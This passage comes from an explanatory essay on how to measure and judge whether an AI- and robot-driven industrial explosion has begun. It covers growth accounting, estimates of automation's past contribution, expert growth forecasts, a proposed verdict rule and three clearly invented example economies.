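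Narrow series are noisier, which cancels part of this advantage. If machinery output normally varies five times as much as GDP, the signal is 20 times as clear as it is in GDP, instead of 100 times. With yearly doublings, it would still become visible a little over four years sooner.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), recommends several narrow data series for following AI. Figures for data-center construction come out monthly and rise before firms buy the computers to put inside. Investment in computers is a larger part of the spending, but it includes ordinary office machines. Semiconductor production shows whether supply is expanding to meet demand. If investment rises while production stays flat, the likely cause is a shortage or a shift to imports. Soto and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the data fit a construction boom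 better than widespread replacement of workers.

The series to test for an industrial explosion are monthly output of machinery, metals and electrical equipment, and the hours people work in those industries. Rising output with flat or falling hours would be a reason to start auditing suppliers. In American durable manufacturing, which includes all of these industries, output grew at an annual rate of 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026, and hours grew at 1.7%.

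Soto and colleagues also compare productivity in sectors with high, medium and low exposure to AI, and say that a widening gap could be early evidence that AI is raising productivity. Their high-exposure group is information, finance, and professional and business services. Manufacturing is in the medium group, and construction, utilities and transport are in the low group. An industrial explosion would have to raise productivity in the medium and low groups, so it could narrow the gap. A sharp rise in output per hour in construction would be especially informative, because people still do most of the work of building factories.

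## Settling the cause and reaching a verdict

Suppose output of machinery, metals and electrical equipment has broken away from its old trend, and no recovery, war or catch-up explains it. A judge still has to show that machines making machines caused the growth. Economists usually look for causes with growth accounting, which divides growth in output among its inputs:

growth of output = s_K × growth of capital + s_L × growth of labor + growth of total factor productivity.

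Here s_K and s_L are capital's and labor's shares of income, and total factor productivity is whatever the inputs don't explain.

If capital earns half of all income and grows 20% a year, while hours of work grow 2% and output grows 12%, capital contributes ten percentage points of that growth, labor one and total factor productivity one. These figures would be the same whether people or robots had built the new capital, because statisticians count a robot as equipment, like a lathe. In a fully automated economy that grew at Binder's rate of 0.59 with fixed technology, capital would earn all the income and account for all the growth. Total factor productivity would not grow, so an analyst could not use its growth to detect the automation.

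### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti adapted growth accounting to estimate how much American productivity growth has depended on machines taking over new tasks. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. Costs are equal at that moment, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If a weld inspection at first costs $10 whether a machine or a person does it, and the machine then improves by 3.6% a year, the machine's inspection costs about $7 ten years later, while a person's still costs about $10.

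Growth in total factor productivity is then

b + s_K × d,

where b is the improvement that does not depend on machines getting better faster than people, and d is how much faster they do. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put s_K at 0.35, b at no more than −0.1% a year and d at no less than 3.6 percentage points. That gives the measured 1.2% a year.

The estimate of b starts with growth in labor productivity, adjusted for labor's share of income, which was 2.3% a year. Some of that growth came from people concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the rest. Machines took over an estimated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, this accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points of growth, which puts b slightly below zero.

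The 1.7% rate is the weakest figure. No agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list each industry's tasks and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate were half as high, the lower limit on d would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and their method would no longer show that automation had mattered much.

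They also ask how much less the country would have grown if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Minimum share of productivity growth lost, 1950–2023 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.3 (main estimate) | 87% |
| 0.5 | 134% (productivity would have fallen) |

The losses are large because the tasks left to people become weak links. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Automation's contribution could therefore be zero, half or 87%, depending partly on whether it includes only the switch to a machine or also the machine's later improvement.

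The 87% figure is a problem for the Manifold criteria, which require major analyses to attribute most of the growth to AI and robotics. If automation already accounted for most productivity growth during seventy ordinary years, a similar finding about a future boom would not show that an industrial explosion had begun. The judge instead has to ask how many capital goods industry could have made if machines had taken over no new tasks since the boom began. The judge can answer this with the audit of human hours, using the best methods from before the boom as the baseline.

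### Where AI capital is made and where it is used

Robots could become much better and cheaper without spreading to the mines, foundries and building sites that an industrial explosion needs. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a draft for an NBER conference, studies a similar problem for AI. It treats AI as capital made up of software, data and computing, and separates the firms that produce this capital from those that use it. It proposes tracking the price of AI capital, which reflects progress among producers, and the share of income it earns, which helps show how far it has spread among users.

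To estimate the price, they collected what AI companies charged for 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026, and fitted a trend to 19 of them. Prices fell by 24.5% a year, or 38.5% after adjustment for the models' scores on a capability index. The second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 56%. It also depends on where the index puts its zero, which is arbitrary, because the adjustment divides each price by the model's score.

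Judging by the income figures, digital capital does not seem to have spread very far. Its share of American business income has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly among software producers. In other industries it has risen only modestly. Part of the difference arises because a firm that rents computing from a cloud company records a purchase of services, not capital. When Bontadini and colleagues added cloud payments back, the share in other industries was noticeably higher. Rented robots would cause the same accounting problem, because a foundry that paid for robots by the hour could automate most of its work without owning any new capital.

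A technology can also spread while its share of costs falls. Suppose a factory spends equally on robots and workers, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and the price of robot work halves. The factory then uses about 41% more robot work per hour of human work, but robots' share of the combined cost falls from 50% to 41%. Bontadini and colleagues estimate elasticities below 1 for every pair of inputs they studied. In one of their simulations, the price of computing equipment and software falls 10% a year, and its share of costs reaches zero within 30 years.

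These estimates predate the current AI boom and exclude mining, energy and construction because the data were too noisy. Those industries matter more to an industrial explosion than most of the nine included. For robots, a judge should therefore count the hours of robot work in each industry as well as the cost of that work. If robot work gets cheaper every year but hardly spreads beyond robot makers, the progress has not yet reached the rest of the supply chain.

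### How much weight expert agreement deserves

Leaving the verdict to experts could mean waiting decades for them to agree. The historian Arnold Toynbee dated the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, but his lectures, which popularized the term in English, didn't appear until 1884. People had noticed the factories long before they settled on a name.

Historians still disagree about how many such revolutions there have been. In *Technological Revolutions*, Perez and Murray Leach (2022) reviewed the competing accounts and found no settled definition. They had hoped to compare the historical data behind these accounts, but the data were too scarce and contentious. For the British Industrial Revolution alone, they cite conflicting growth figures from four groups of scholars. They conclude that nobody can judge the accounts correct or incorrect, because each divides history to answer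 a different question.

Their own approach is to identify a technological revolution by its raw materials, general-purpose technologies, infrastructure and forms of organization, then follow it through periods of installation, bust and boom. These criteria are useful for describing a completed change, but they would be hard to apply in the third year of a robot boom, when nobody knows whether a bust is coming.

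Expert agreement can also be circular. Without a set test, economists might call a boom an industrial explosion because investors do, while investors cite the economists. Forecasting studies reduce this problem by specifying in advance what a panel should look for. For example, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described three levels of AI progress and asked people which one a panel of experts would choose as the best match for AI at the end of 2030. The panel would still need judgment, since AI might match one description in software and another in robotics, but outsiders could check its reasons against the written descriptions.

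Experts are most useful for narrow questions, such as whether an audit of human hours missed an important supplier, or which factory had the best methods before the boom. They should answer separately before they discuss the case, so that agreement among them is some evidence that they are right.

### What experts expect

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the average yearly growth of American GDP over the five years leading up to 2030 and to 2050. People gave one overall forecast and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world as cheaply and reliably as people can, though regulation or slow adoption could still delay their use.

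| Group (number who answered) | Median for 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | Median for 2045–2049, everything considered | Median for 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (64) | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts from industry and policy (47) | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts (35) | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public (261) | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

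Even with rapid AI progress, none of these medians comes close to catch-up growth, let alone an explosion. In that scenario, economists gave about a 5% chance, and AI experts about a 10% chance, that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 10% a year. They explained their modest forecasts mainly by how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to spread, but also by an aging population and shortages of energy and chips.

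These are careful forecasts, and respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. But only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts completed it, and all the answers came in before most of the AI progress of 2026. The question was also about GDP, which could rise slowly while production of machines multiplied. The rapid scenario didn't specify robots that could build robot factories without people, so someone could accept Binder's calculation and still forecast 4%.

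Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mostly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise attributes the divide largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

A much smaller survey came closer to covering physical growth. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a 2025 pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, about extreme events. One sign of extreme change was world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The AI specialists' median probability was above 18% for every extreme event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

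The two groups' forecasts still differed when both were asked to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold. The specialists generally took this to mean that AI could do everything people can, so they expected energy use to change enormously. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that. There were 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different answers could change the medians substantially.

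A doubling of world energy use in one year would also be a very late sign of an industrial explosion. Suppose a region that uses a tenth of the world's energy doubles its use every year while use elsewhere stays flat. World energy use would rise by 10% in the first year and by only 64% in the fifth.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus were far more optimistic than the economists. In late 2024, on the question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, they gave a 59% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. The 166 forecasters chose to take part and may have expected more from AI than most people do. They also assumed AI that matches people, whereas the rapid scenario left some tasks to humans.

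Before an explosion begins, these forecasts can help a judge decide how much evidence to demand. They can't show whether one has begun, which requires observations of what the machines have done.

### A rule for the verdict

A small group of factories could be multiplying long before it affects a whole region, so a yes-or-no verdict is not enough. The rule below uses the earlier definition of "under way" and adds a stricter test for small sectors.

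| Verdict | Necessary conditions |
|---|---|
| Under way | A region meets the earlier definition: within five years, at least half the listed items have tripled and electricity generation has doubled, and machines did most of the work |
| Begun but small | A group of automated factories that started with at least $1 billion of equipment has tripled its capacity within five years, and human work and outside parts made up less than 10% of the cost of the new capacity |
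| Stalled | Industry once qualified as "under way" or "begun but small", but its automated capacity has grown by less than 15% a year for two years in a row |
| Not begun | Industry has never qualified as "under way" or "begun but small" |

The 10% limit is strict because a small sector can buy whatever it lacks from the ordinary economy without straining supply. It could double several times that way, which would be only weak evidence of an industrial explosion. The judge should value the sector's purchases at prices from before the boom, so that a shortage can't change the result, and trace both the purchases and the human work through the whole supply chain. Before doing any of this, the judge should check whether growth has stopped, because output can still be three times its level of five years earlier after it has.

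Other evidence can support a verdict but cannot replace a necessary condition. It includes investment climbing toward 40% of GDP, robot prices that no longer follow wages, automated factories that need less outside money each year, and agreement among experts. Each of these could have another cause. They are mainly useful for deciding when an audit of human hours is worth the expense and how confident to be in the result.

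If nobody has done the audit, the judge should say so. When a region meets both growth conditions but has no reliable figures for human work, the judge can only guess whether the verdict should be "under way" or "not begun".

### Three invented economies

Each of the three economies below makes more than a tenth of the world's manufactured goods. The judge uses the list of seven capital goods and materials suggested earlier.

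| After five years | Catch-up economy | Economy with a small automated sector | Economy with a chip boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of industrial output | 15% | 3% | 6% |
| Listed items that tripled | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Electricity generation (start = 1) | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Human hours per unit of capital goods, compared with the best methods anywhere at the start | 90% | 95% | 95% |
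| Growth of the fastest-growing group of factories | 5-fold (robot plants) | 32-fold (automated sector) | 6-fold (chip plants) |
| Human work and outside parts in that group's new capacity | 60% | 5% | 70% |
| Verdict | Not begun | Begun but small | Not begun |

The catch-up economy grows 15% a year, so its industrial output doubles in five years (1.15⁵ = 2.01). Electricity generation just passes the test, but too few of the listed items triple, and people still do most of the work. Suppose the country needed 100 human hours to make a machine at the start and now needs 45, while the best foreign factories needed 50 throughout. People then do 90% of the work measured against the foreign factories' 50 hours, but only 45% measured against the country's own original 100. A judge who used the country's own standard and allowed eight years for output to triple (1.15⁸ = 3.06) would call the same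 economy "under way". Either change alone would not alter the verdict.

In the second economy, the automated sector starts with $1 billion of equipment and doubles every year. After five years it has $32 billion, which is too little to noticeably change national statistics. Its closure is 95% by cost, so 5% of the cost of each new factory goes to human work and parts that the sector can't make. In the fifth year it adds $16 billion of equipment and needs $0.8 billion of outside work and parts.

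Suppose the ordinary economy can never provide more than $10 billion of those supplies a year. The sector would need $6.4 billion in the eighth year and $12.8 billion in the ninth, so it could no longer double.

| Year | Equipment at the start of the year | Equipment added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $128 billion | $128 billion | 100% |
| 9 | $256 billion | $200 billion | 78% |
| 10 | $456 billion | $200 billion | 44% |
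| 12 | $856 billion | $200 billion | 23% |
| 15 | $1,456 billion | $200 billion | 14% |

If we ignore wear, growth would not have stayed below 15% for two years until the end of the sixteenth year, so anyone using the rule would be slow to call this a stall. Someone who defined a stall as growth falling below half its peak would call it in the tenth year, even though the sector was still growing by 44%. If closure rose to 99% before the ninth year, the sector could keep doubling for two more years before reaching the same limit.

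In the chip-boom economy, outside firms with many workers supplied most of the new buildings and chipmaking machines. Suppose wages inside the chip plants are only 8% of the plants' costs. A judge who counted only those wages would miss the outside workers, see a six-fold expansion with hardly any human work, and wrongly conclude that an explosion had "begun but small".

If the judge drew up the list of goods after the boom and filled it with chips, servers, chipmaking machines and transformers, more than half the items might have tripled. The verdict would still be "not begun", because electricity generation grew by only 40% and people did nearly all the work of making capital goods.

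### Where reasonable judges would differ

The most serious disagreement would be about the small automated sector. Jones argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. If the sector can make 95% of its own equipment, an economist who agrees with Jones might say that the missing 5% matters more than the 95%, while an optimist might answer that the sector will soon make the rest. Both could still accept the verdict "begun but small", because it describes what the sector has done so far. They would disagree about whether the next verdict will be "under way" or "stalled", and they could test this by tracking whether closure rises faster than the sector's need for outside supplies.

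Judges could also disagree about who should count as making a machine. If a technician watches ten robots assemble gearboxes, one auditor might record only the minutes the technician spends intervening, and another the whole shift. If each robot needs two three-minute interventions an hour, the technician is busy for the whole hour and both auditors record the same amount of work. If each robot needs only one, the first auditor records half as much as the second. The whole shift is the better measure, because the factory can't run without someone standing by.

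If a choice like this could change the verdict, the judge should publish both results, for example that the explosion is under way if only interventions count but has not begun if standby time counts too. Readers can then see which fact to investigate next.
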